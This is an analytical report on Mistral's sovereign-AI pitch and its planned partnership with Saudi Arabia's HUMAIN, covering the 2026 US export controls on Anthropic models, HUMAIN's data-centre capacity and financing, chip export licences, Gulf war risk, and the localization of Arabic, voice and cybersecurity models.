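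President Macron wanted access to the American models as well. At the G7 summit in Evian the next day, he called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He asked the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case it refused. He also led talks on supplying the American models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

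Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, suggested that Europe build smaller, more efficient models instead of racing to catch up with American systems. She doubted that closing a gap of only a few percentage points would justify the cost, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with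 the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### How far the directive supports Mistral

Mensch had said in 2025 that US firms had "the keys" to their models and that countries should not leave the off switch to someone else, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. The directive proved him right about closed models. The developer runs them, so a government with power over the developer can stop them everywhere at once. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on its own machines does not face this risk in the same form. A government could forbid the developer to publish new versions or support old ones, but it could not switch off the hospital's copy through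 an order to the developer.

The directive therefore supports the condition about open weights much more than the one about where data stays. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026) three days after the directive. The note argues that hosting data and computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cutoff of American services. Anthropic would have had to obey the directive even if Fable 5 had been moved to a data centre near Paris.

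The same reasoning applies to Mistral's own hosted services. Mistral has to obey French and EU law, so a customer outside Europe who used its endpoints would depend on the French government, instead of the US government, for continued access. Some customers may trust the French government more, but they can remove this particular dependence only by running the weights themselves on machines they control.

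The harm from the cutoff is also easy to exaggerate. A week into it, Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, argued in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that Europe was not much worse off for the time being, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and was still available, and open models were only months behind. Shamir also expected access to return, which it did 12 days later. He made an exception for cybersecurity, where defenders need the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do. That exception matters for the HUMAIN deal because cybersecurity is one of its two starting points, and an open model that is behind the best ones is least satisfactory there.

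Mensch conceded in June that "we do not yet own the best language models". A model that a customer controls can have other weaknesses too. The Next Web cites an Estonian study in which Mistral's top model ranked around 47th of 60 at filtering Russian disinformation. A customer with the weights could try to fix that through further training, but would have to notice the problem and pay for the work.

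The government's motive is unclear. Shamir thought it plausible that officials wanted Fable 5 offline for everyone and used export controls because they were available. If so, the order is weaker evidence of American hostility towards allies than many European politicians assumed. The motive makes little difference, though, to a customer planning for the next cutoff. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month, which suggests the intervention was not an isolated case.

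In February Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told other governments that they could buy American AI and have sovereign infrastructure, data and models within their own borders. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* points out that after the June directive, American suppliers could not assure those governments that the technology would remain available. Open weights provide that assurance for the model a customer already has, but not for later ones.

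### Is it mainly a sales pitch?

Mistral has used sovereignty as a selling point. The Next Web reported that when the marketing executive Brian Hall joined in June, he credited Anthropic and Washington with showing why Mistral was "in such an interesting position". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which examines how technology companies use the idea, lists data localization, sovereign clouds and multilingual models among the concrete forms that vague political wishes take. Mistral sells or plans to sell versions of all three.

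The more serious charge is that Mistral depends on the companies it urges its customers to be wary of. Raconteur points out that it distributes its models through Microsoft, Google and Amazon while campaigning to move European AI work off American infrastructure. Its data centres run on Nvidia chips, as do many other sovereign AI projects. According to Forkast, Nvidia supplies the hardware for 45% of the projects in one index.

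Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, answered this at a conference in Aspen four days before the directive. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," he said of the chips, adding that "it's really about getting control where we can", Gerut (2026) reports in *‘Getting control where we can’*. He also denied that Mistral's appeal rests on avoiding American technology, saying "It's not really about not being American." He said Mistral wanted to be a global company and that customers saw a European company as more neutral.

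Lacroix's answer is a reasonable defence of the definition. A bank that controls its data and its model but not the source of its chips is better off than one that controls none of them, and selling through American clouds is consistent with letting customers choose. But it is a poor defence of the August package's larger claim that every country "must be in control" of its models and computing, because it implies that no country supplied by Mistral can be in control while the chips come from the United States.

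Mistral also doesn't apply its own conditions to everything it sells. According to Forkast, it combines open-weight models with closed commercial ones for coding and voice, and customers cannot own a closed model "on open weights". The work with HUMAIN is due to start with voice and cybersecurity.

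## Computing capacity in HUMAIN's data centres

HUMAIN's data centres could let Mistral offer hosted models in the Gulf, which its regional endpoints did not cover in August 2026. But Mistral agreed only to "explore using" the data centres, and neither company said how Mistral would use them.

### What "using" a data centre can mean

Mistral could rent space, power and cooling from HUMAIN and bring its own chips. Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, seems to be planning something similar at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. It has signed a preliminary framework agreement to take up to 50 megawatts there, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

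Alternatively, Mistral could rent chips that HUMAIN has already installed and load its own models onto them. Mistral sells a similar service in Europe, giving customers access to Nvidia chips that they don't have to source or operate.

HUMAIN could also run the whole service, using model weights from Mistral to answer customers' requests on its own machines. HUMAIN's cloud already hosts other developers' models for ministries and companies, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

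| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting space and power | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral, or HUMAIN by cutting the power |
| Renting installed chips | HUMAIN | Mistral | Mistral, or HUMAIN by withdrawing the chips |
| HUMAIN runs the service | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | HUMAIN, or Mistral if its licence lets it withdraw the model |

Under any of these arrangements, HUMAIN or the Saudi state, which controls it, could stop the model from running. A contract might forbid this or make it expensive, but not physically harder. In practice, the arrangements differ in what Mistral would have left after a dispute. If Mistral owned the chips, it would still have valuable hardware, though in a building it did not control.

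HUMAIN is evidently willing to let a foreign company operate machines on its premises. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) announced the two companies' plans to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips in a single facility. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would deploy and manage the chips, according to *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, a press release from the same month.

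Mistral's European projects suggest that it would rent space in HUMAIN's data centres for its own hardware. It worked with the data centre company Eclairion on its main French site and is working with EcoDataCenter in Sweden, and Lacroix has praised "owning the hardware layer". But renting HUMAIN's chips would be quicker for a small start, because HUMAIN would already have imported them. The phrase "data center infrastructure" in the announcement could describe either arrangement.

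### What HUMAIN has running

HUMAIN's operating capacity is much smaller than its targets. In August 2025, Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* described an inference hub that HUMAIN ran with Groq to serve users in more than 130 countries. HUMAIN added a cloud service with Nvidia's B300 chips in September 2026. It did not give the size of the service's cluster, but said it would expand the service to roughly 35 megawatts by mid-2027.

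HUMAIN said customers were already using more than 90% of the cluster. Middle East AI News took this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. That may be true, but a small cluster is easy to fill, especially when government ministries are among the customers. For Mistral, the figure mainly means that the cluster has little spare capacity at present.

In August 2025, Amin said that HUMAIN's data centres in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The cloud figures are far below the planned total of up to 200 megawatts, but this does not prove that the sites are late, since HUMAIN also has to provide capacity for other customers.

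### What is under construction or financed

Several larger projects have progressed past the announcement stage. In September 2026, Middle East AI News reported that HUMAIN was building 250 megawatts of capacity and wanted its planned $2.5 billion fund to help pay for it. The Saudi technology company Al Moammar Information Systems has a contract for this work worth more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion), according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

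At Oxagon, HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 megawatts of a campus that they want to expand to 1.5 gigawatts. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported on 1 September that they expect this first part to be available in 2028. According to Nexithon Technologies, however, capacity is due to arrive in stages from the last quarter of 2027. Nebius would take half of this capacity.

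Another 100-megawatt project, in Riyadh, is less advanced. HUMAIN was still inviting bids from builders in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported that HUMAIN brought in a contractor in September for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus. The contractor was hired on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which usually means helping with design before the main construction contract.

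On 8 November, HUMAIN signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state lender. The loans follow a January framework in which Infra (2026) outlined non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion in financing and up to 250 megawatts of data centre capacity. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the loans as the first under Infra's programme for AI data centres.

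HUMAIN can borrow up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts of capacity, and up to $373 million for substations and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. It still has to pay for nearly all of the buildings and chips that would use that power, so the gigawatt is not yet computing capacity. Nexithon Technologies thinks it sensible to start with the grid because connections take so long to build, but notes that HUMAIN could have idle capacity if tenants are slow to arrive. Neither side has disclosed how much HUMAIN has borrowed so far.

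Infra's lending rules also help explain why HUMAIN might want Mistral as a tenant. When financing closes, customers must have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or be in advanced negotiations for it. A signed commitment from Mistral could therefore help HUMAIN borrow before Mistral pays any rent.

### The 84-megawatt plan and the larger targets

On 22 October 2026, HUMAIN announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. Of this, 50 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) sets out the rest of The National's report:

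- 14 megawatts of B300 systems, with about 6,000 chips. HUMAIN planned to begin installing them in the last quarter of 2026.
- 70 megawatts of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, with about 21,000 chips. The American customer's 50 megawatts had a target date of June 2027, and HUMAIN's cloud would get the other 20 in July or August. Both parts still depended on final agreements.

The B300 systems work out at about 2.3 kilowatts per chip and the Vera Rubin systems at 3.3, so a megawatt can power fewer of the newer chips.

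HUMAIN did not say whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets, but some probably do. Without the American customer's share, the plan comes to 34 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity HUMAIN said in September its cloud would reach by mid-2027. Mistral would have to share those 34 megawatts with the ministries and companies already using the cloud.

HUMAIN's targets are much larger. In May 2025, Nvidia announced that HUMAIN would build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, and that November HUMAIN spoke of up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years. The 200-megawatt Qualcomm target dates from October 2025. By November 2025, HUMAIN also had a $10 billion deal with the American chipmaker AMD for 500 megawatts within five years, according to Fortune (2025), and a plan for a site of more than 500 megawatts with Elon Musk's company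 xAI. Adding these figures together could count some capacity twice, because the xAI site would use Nvidia chips and may count towards the Nvidia target.

HUMAIN's overall target for 2030 was 1.9 gigawatts in September 2026 and 3 gigawatts in November. In September, Middle East AI News reported a plan for 1 gigawatt by 2027. Even if HUMAIN had 300 megawatts running by the end of 2027, which would be fast progress, it would have to add 900 megawatts in each of the next three years to reach 3 gigawatts. Each year's addition would be nearly twice the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026. The 3-gigawatt target is of very little use for estimating how much capacity Mistral could rent in the next two years.

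### Mistral's own sites

Mistral has announced less capacity than HUMAIN but has done well at bringing it into operation. Its main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. VentureBeat (2026) puts the site's capacity at 40 megawatts, though a figure of about 44 is also cited, and reports that Mistral has trained models there since early 2026. By either figure, the site has more capacity than HUMAIN expects its Nvidia cloud to have in mid-2027.

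Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) announced a 10-megawatt site at nearby Les Ulis, solely for inference, which the company planned to open in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral is also developing a site at Borlänge in Sweden through 2027, where it will install Vera Rubin chips. It aims to have 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030. The two French sites provide only about a quarter of the 2027 target, so Mistral, like HUMAIN, still has to build most of its planned capacity.

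Mistral describes its gigawatt of capacity as "across the EU", so any capacity it used in Saudi Arabia would presumably be additional. Mistral has also agreed to rent part of its European capacity to Microsoft, so the location of new capacity probably matters to it as well as the amount.

### How much the money could buy

Some of the "hundreds of millions of Euros" may be for computing. A rough estimate based on Bruyères-le-Châtel indicates what such sums would buy.

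1. **Cost of the chips.** Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 chips for a site near Paris, almost certainly this one. At $1.17 to the euro, that is about €710 million.
2. **Chips per megawatt.** Dividing €710 million by 40 megawatts gives about €18 million per megawatt. With 44 megawatts, it would be €16 million.
3. **Cost of the building.** MEED puts the construction contract for HUMAIN's 100-megawatt Riyadh project at an estimated $1 billion, or about €8.5 million per megawatt. A host that supplied both building and chips would therefore spend about €26 million per megawatt.
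4. **Rent.** The host also has to cover electricity, staff, interest and profit. If it charged one and a half times its initial cost over a five-year contract, the rent would be about €40 million per megawatt. The multiple is a guess, but it implies a price of about €2.65 per chip per hour, which readers can compare with market prices.

| Amount spent on computing | Mistral buys chips and rents space | Mistral rents HUMAIN's chips for five years |
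|---|---|---|
| €100 million | About 6 MW, with rent and power extra | About 2.5 MW |
| €300 million | About 17 MW, with rent and power extra | About 7.5 MW |
| €900 million | About 50 MW, with rent and power extra | About 22 MW |

These estimates could be well off. The bank loan may not have covered the full cost of the chips, so the money would buy less. But Mistral has described a €4 billion data centre programme, and if that pays for its first 200 megawatts, the cost is only €20 million per megawatt, including buildings. HUMAIN's new chip loan comes to about €10 million per megawatt, but the full cost may be higher because lenders often finance only part of a purchase.

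Even so, the deal would be a small source of computing. If Mistral spent €300 million on renting chips, it would get less capacity than at Les Ulis. If it spent €900 million and bought its own chips, it would get slightly more than at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Neither would bring it much closer to its 2030 target.

### Inference or training?

The announcement refers to "growing local compute needs", which suggests that Mistral would run models there for customers in the Gulf. A Saudi bank that had to keep its records in the kingdom could use a model hosted by Mistral without buying its own machines. At the Paris site's ratio of chips to power, 7.5 megawatts would support about 2,600 chips. If each copy of a large model needed eight chips, that would be enough for more than 300 copies, a reasonable start for a regional service.

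Training is harder to fit into that much capacity because a large run needs thousands of chips working closely together for weeks. Mistral could adapt existing models to Saudi dialects on a far smaller cluster, but it would have little reason to train its next flagship model on 2,600 rented chips when it has 13,800 near Paris. It would have more reason to do so if it took 50 megawatts or more.

The economic case for Saudi Arabia is stronger for training than for inference. Customers do not care where a developer trained its model, so the developer can choose the cheapest site, and HUMAIN's main selling points are cheap energy and plentiful land. xAI intends to use its planned Saudi site both for inference and for training future versions of its Grok model. Mistral also risks less than xAI by storing its weights in another company's data centre, at least for models whose weights it will publish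 anyway.

In August 2025, only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia, Semafor reported. The ministries and companies now using its cloud suggest that domestic demand has grown since. But Mistral could also use Saudi machines to serve users in other countries where the rules allow it, even if a press release describes the computing capacity as "local".

### US chip export licences

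HUMAIN's plans with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm all depend on the US government, because shipping American companies' advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia requires a US export licence. Buying from all three protects HUMAIN against a shortage at one supplier but not against a change in US policy.

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the export of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Fortune reported. HUMAIN's share was 35,000 GB300 chips, according to Saudi Compute, an unsigned website. This would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits an equal split of the total of up to 70,000 that Middle East AI News gives for HUMAIN and the Abu Dhabi company G42. The department attached security and reporting requirements to the approvals, but their detailed terms are not public.

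At the Paris site's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would use about 100 megawatts. HUMAIN and xAI planned to use about 18,000 chips of this type in their first cluster, which could take up half the allowance. Filling three gigawatts would take around a million chips, about 30 times as many as the licence covers. The 27,000 chips in the October plan are different Nvidia products, so it is unclear whether the 2025 approval covers them. HUMAIN will need many more approvals in either case.

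*Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the United States recently moved the UAE into a more trusted export category, A:5, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia does not have that status. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

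American officials worry mainly about China. Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and Aramco has spoken openly about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Fortune reported both points a year before Aramco bought 49% of HUMAIN, a purchase that strengthens the critics' case against the exports.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). This makes HUMAIN's choice of customers more important, but HUMAIN already needed licences for its chips, so the rule probably changes less for it than for data centres in countries where buyers didn't need them. Mistral and the foreign companies that HUMAIN has named as users of its data centres, such as xAI, Amazon and Nebius, are not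 Chinese.

The exception could be MiniMax, the Chinese developer Saudi Arabia turned to for an Arabic model in September. If MiniMax trains that model in a HUMAIN data centre, the rule might well apply, and other tenants there could face delays in getting new chips. Nobody has reported where MiniMax will train it. The rule seems less likely to apply to Mistral's own hosting of a Chinese open model, because Mistral would be the one using the chips.

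If Mistral rented chips that HUMAIN had already imported, HUMAIN would have dealt with the main licence. If Mistral brought its own, it would need American approval to ship them, even from France, because US controls also cover re-exports. Chips already in Saudi Arabia would keep working if Washington stopped issuing licences, but neither company could easily add to or replace them.

### War risk

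The 2026 war with Iran showed that data centres in the Gulf can be military targets. In early March, drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS had to move customers' work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged". Hancock describes the strikes as the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres.

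HUMAIN said in September that its construction timeline was still on track. The risk varies by site. Dammam is on the Gulf coast, a short distance from Bahrain, while Riyadh is well inland and Oxagon is on the other side of the country. Hancock thinks HUMAIN may struggle to secure long-term customers in these conditions, and it is unclear how far the danger will deter investors. Nebius's framework agreement and the unnamed American customer's agreement for 50 megawatts suggest that some foreign companies are still interested, although neither is final.

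For Mistral, a strike would probably do more harm to inference than to training. Developers save copies of a model during training, so Mistral could resume an interrupted run in France if it kept copies there. A Saudi bank's service would be harder to move. AWS could shift its customers' work abroad, but a bank that chose Mistral to keep its data inside the kingdom would have ruled that out. The bank's service would need a second Saudi site with spare chips, which would raise the cost of every megawatt in the estimate above.

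## Arabic, voice and cybersecurity models

Ten days after announcing its plans with Mistral, HUMAIN unveiled an Arabic model called humain-m3. The Chinese developer MiniMax made it by training one of its existing models further on Arabic text, a good example of localization. Any Arabic model that Mistral develops for HUMAIN will have to compete with humain-m3.

### Why Arabic is hard for a language model

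Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and use it for contracts, news and official letters, but they talk to their families and their banks in dialect. "What do you want?" is *madha turid* in the standard, *wesh tabi* in Riyadh and *esh tibgha* in Jeddah. More than 300 million people speak Arabic natively, in roughly 30 dialects, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. A model trained mainly on books, laws and news articles has few examples of dialect to learn from.

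Writers also leave out most short vowels. The letters *ktb* can stand for *kataba* (he wrote), *kutub* (books) or *kutiba* (it was written), and readers work out which from context. Arabic also joins what English writes separately, so *wasayaktubunaha* is one word meaning "and they will write it". The review *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025) identifies the dialects and this variety of word forms as a continuing problem in training ALLaM, the Saudi model that HUMAIN now develops.

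Good Arabic text is scarce, so developers often translate English material. A translated banking textbook may be in faultless Arabic and still assume that every loan charges interest, which Islamic banks avoid. The Abu Dhabi developers of Falcon-Arabic used native Arabic text instead, according to *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*. But *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) found that translations helped its model connect knowledge learned in English with knowledge learned in Arabic.

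### How a developer localizes a model

A developer first collects text. For ALLaM, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) gathered more than 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in Arabic and English, with help from over 400 experts and 160 government organisations, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). A French company could not easily get that kind of help on its own. Dialect speech takes even more work to collect, because people have to record and transcribe it, and the dialects have no standard spelling.

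A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. The usual method starts with small units, such as single characters, and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. If most of the training text is English, common English words become single tokens while Arabic words stay in pieces. Customers cannot change this. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that the developer sets the vocabulary during training, and every later request carries the extra tokens.

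*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) measured about 2.4 tokens per Arabic word, against 1.5 to 1.6 per English word. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since one Arabic word can express what takes several words in English. Running two tokenizers on the same Arabic text is fairer, and *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026) did this with a 368-word sample. The tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, split the sample into 803 tokens. Adding about 27,000 Arabic tokens to its vocabulary reduced the count to 664.

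Suppose a Saudi insurer sends a model claim files of 5,000 Arabic words each, at €1 per million tokens. The model has a context window of 128,000 tokens, the most text it can process at once.

| | Original tokenizer | With added Arabic tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Tokens per claim file | About 10,900 | About 9,000 |
| Cost of reading a million files | About €10,900 | About €9,000 |
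| Arabic words that fit in the window | About 58,700 | About 70,900 |

With the original tokenizer, the insurer pays 21% more for the same work and can fit about 12,000 fewer words in the context window. Answers also take longer because the model has to write more tokens, one at a time. An insurer might not notice an extra €1,900, but a company running Arabic models for a whole country would need roughly a fifth more chips.

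The gap can be much larger. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) reports that a new tokenizer for Meta's Llama model cut the average input from 1,532 tokens to 410. However, the researchers built the tokenizer from the same essays they measured, which exaggerates the reduction.

New tokens have no learned meaning at first, so the developer has to train the model further. Bari and colleagues compare this step to learning a second language. They expanded the vocabulary and continued training on a mix of Arabic and English so that the model would learn Arabic without forgetting English.

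At this point the model can continue an Arabic text but may not answer a question properly, so the developer trains it on sample requests with good answers, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. Bari and colleagues found that a model tuned well in this way can outperform larger models with poorer tuning.

Finally, native speakers have to test the model, because automatic tests can miss what matters to them. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), Saudi speakers rated a small version of ALLaM, tuned for Saudi dialect, against AceGPT, another Arabic model. The two models followed the prompts about equally well, scoring 91.5% and 90.2%, but ALLaM scored 69% for correct dialect and AceGPT scored 29%.

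### The models HUMAIN already has

SDAIA launched ALLaM in 2023. It built some early versions on Meta's Llama 2 and trained others from scratch. The main version, ALLaM 34B, has 34 billion parameters and powers HUMAIN Chat, a chatbot launched in August 2025 (HUMAIN, 2025). HUMAIN refined the model with more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators. HUMAIN also uses ALLaM internally and on its Horizon computers.

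HUMAIN said that the Canadian developer Cohere had independently verified ALLaM 34B as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world. The claim does not rank ALLaM against American, Chinese or French models. Cohere has since become HUMAIN's partner in developing Arabic models.

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested the model through HUMAIN Chat. The model averaged 4.74 out of 5 for standard Arabic and 4.92 for switching between Arabic and English, but 4.21 for dialects, the lowest of the published averages. These scores are all high, but they suggest that HUMAIN has most to gain from outside help with dialects.

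The newer humain-m3 is much larger. It has 428 billion parameters, and MiniMax trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of native Arabic text, according to a HUMAIN release carried by GDN Online. HUMAIN opened it to researchers and developers for testing in September and aimed to publish the weights in October, after safety training. MiniMax had released the underlying model three months earlier, which shows how quickly a developer can localize a strong existing model.

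Alhamawi reported in November that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be "available in Saudi Arabia" in December 2026, alongside the rollout of HUMAIN's AI stack. HUMAIN may not have built the model, and it is unlikely to be Mistral's Large 4, which has about a third as many parameters.

### The models Mistral already has

Mistral launched Mistral Saba, an Arabic model and its first for a particular region, in February 2025 for the Middle East and South Asia. Saba had 24 billion parameters, fewer than ALLaM 34B. It is now useful mainly as evidence of Mistral's experience with Arabic, since Large 4, the current flagship, is a far stronger base for new models.

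Mistral introduced its Voxtral family of speech models in July 2025 with open weights. By February 2026, its transcription models covered 13 languages, including Arabic. That coverage is weak evidence of how well Voxtral handles Saudi dialects, because a model that supports Arabic may transcribe a newsreader well but a caller from Jeddah badly.

Mistral also brings experience in adapting models to specialised work. In May 2026, it said it was a central partner in BMW's project to build models that reason about engineering data, for uses such as crash simulation. For both engineering data and Arabic, Mistral has to train a general model on material that only the partner can supply.

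### How they rank

The best independent comparisons come from Stanford's HELM project, which publishes its prompts and the models' answers for others to check. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) used seven common tests, including school exams, grammar questions and a translated English test. General multilingual models did better than open-weight models made specifically for Arabic. The researchers suggested this might be because even the newest family of Arabic models they tested was more than a year old.

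In May 2026, *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026) tested models on business tasks. ALLaM and the other open models trained for Arabic again trailed. Google's Gemma 4, a general model with only 31 billion parameters, ranked highest among open-weight models and third overall, scoring 0.738 out of 1. The test included Mistral's Large models, but not Large 4, which did not exist yet.

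LLM-X ranked first with a score of 0.826. Arabic.AI, which makes LLM-X, helped develop the leaderboard. The published prompts and answers make outright cheating difficult, but a company that helps choose the tasks is likely to choose ones that matter to its own product.

On the same leaderboard's questions about United Arab Emirates law, the best score was 0.99 when the prompt included the relevant statute and 0.495 when it did not. A Saudi bank might therefore gain more from a system that finds the right regulation and adds it to the prompt than from more training.

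HUMAIN ran its own comparison for humain-m3. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) gives the average scores on seven public Arabic tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| humain-m3 | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3, before the Arabic training | 80.34% |

The Arabic training added a substantial nine points. But two general-purpose American models came within about two points of humain-m3, so a customer who only wants good standard Arabic can get it without a specialized model. The better reasons to build one are dialects, speech and control over the system, and exam-style tests measure none of these well.

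### Voice

A voice agent in a call centre transcribes the caller's speech, works out an answer and reads it aloud. Dialect can cause transcription errors because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper tend to convert regional speech into the written standard, as Middle East AI News notes. This hardly matters when a caller reports a lost card, but it matters more when a customer makes a complaint or agrees to a loan, because the bank's transcript would no longer contain the customer's own words.

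Saudi callers also mix languages, sometimes within a single word. Someone who wants to cancel an order might say *abgha akansil al-order*, where *akansil* is the English "cancel" conjugated as an Arabic verb. A recogniser that has to identify the language before transcribing it would struggle with this. ALLaM's high score for switching languages is only limited evidence that a voice system would cope, because recognising mixed speech over a phone line is a different problem from reading mixed text.

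An Arabic chatbot can print *ktb* and leave the reader to supply the missing vowels, but a voice agent has to choose a pronunciation. It must also choose a dialect, since callers may find the Arabic of news broadcasts stiff. To sound natural, it has to reply within about a second, which favours smaller models in nearby data centres and gives Mistral a practical reason to want capacity in Saudi Arabia.

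Voice may also have been a gap in HUMAIN's range. The model underneath humain-m3 accepts text, images and video but produces only text, according to SemiAnalysis, so humain-m3 probably cannot hold a phone conversation by itself. HUMAIN does have relevant research. Its *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* includes SawtArabi, a collection of standard, dialectal and mixed-language speech for training and testing systems that read Arabic aloud.

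In November 2026, HUMAIN announced HUMAIN Voice, a product that overlaps with much of what it plans to develop with Mistral. It combines speech recognition, speech output and voice agents, and supports the Najdi dialect of central Saudi Arabia, the Hijazi dialect of the west and switching between Arabic and English, according to Telecompaper's *Humain Voice debuts as Arabic-first speech AI*. It is unclear whether Mistral contributed to the product. If so, the collaboration has moved faster than either company has disclosed; otherwise, Mistral will have to offer something better than what HUMAIN already sells.

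Call recordings would probably be the most valuable contribution to a joint voice model. Saudi banks and telecommunications companies presumably hold years of real conversations in every local dialect, with the noise and interruptions that studio recordings lack. HUMAIN is better placed than Mistral to ask for these recordings, though the companies would need a lawful way to use customers' voices.

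### Cybersecurity

Much less of the cybersecurity work depends on Arabic, because program code and system logs look much the same in Riyadh as in Paris. Arabic matters mainly for spotting fraudulent messages, especially ones in convincing local dialect, and for explaining incidents to managers and regulators. Here, "localization" probably means fitting a model to Saudi rules and to the systems Saudi companies run.

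Mistral and HUMAIN have not said what their model would do, but the defensive uses of such models are well known. Suppose a bank's security software raises 10,000 alerts a day and all but a few are false alarms. A model could read each alert, compare it with recent network activity and pass the suspicious ones to an analyst. It could also search the bank's programs for flaws, suggest repairs and work out what malicious code was meant to do.

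Buyers have strong reasons to want such a model inside their own network. It needs access to source code, network layouts and lists of unpatched vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to break in. Sending this information to an outside supplier creates a second place from which it could be stolen. Some industrial networks have no internet connection, so they could not use a hosted model.

A local model would also keep working if an attack cut the bank off from the internet, or after an order like the June 2026 directive. It might refuse fewer legitimate requests, too. Developers of closed models train them to refuse requests that look like hacking, and a defender's request for help confirming that a flaw is real can look much like an attacker's. A customer that holds the weights can train the model further to change that behaviour.

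Publishing the weights of a strong cybersecurity model is awkward because attackers could use them too. A model that finds flaws in a bank's own software can also find them in another bank's. Mistral and HUMAIN could avoid this problem by giving the weights only to vetted customers under a private licence. Each customer would still control its own copy, and the model would meet Mistral's definition of sovereign AI in practice without being open to the public.

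### Adapting a model or building one

Adapting a model costs far less than building a frontier one, as a rough calculation shows.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each parameter in use. MiniMax's model uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, so training it on a trillion Arabic tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²³ calculations. A modern Nvidia chip would need about 38,000 hours to do this, assuming 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. At €2.65 an hour, the rent implied by the earlier estimate of computing costs, that would cost only about €100,000.

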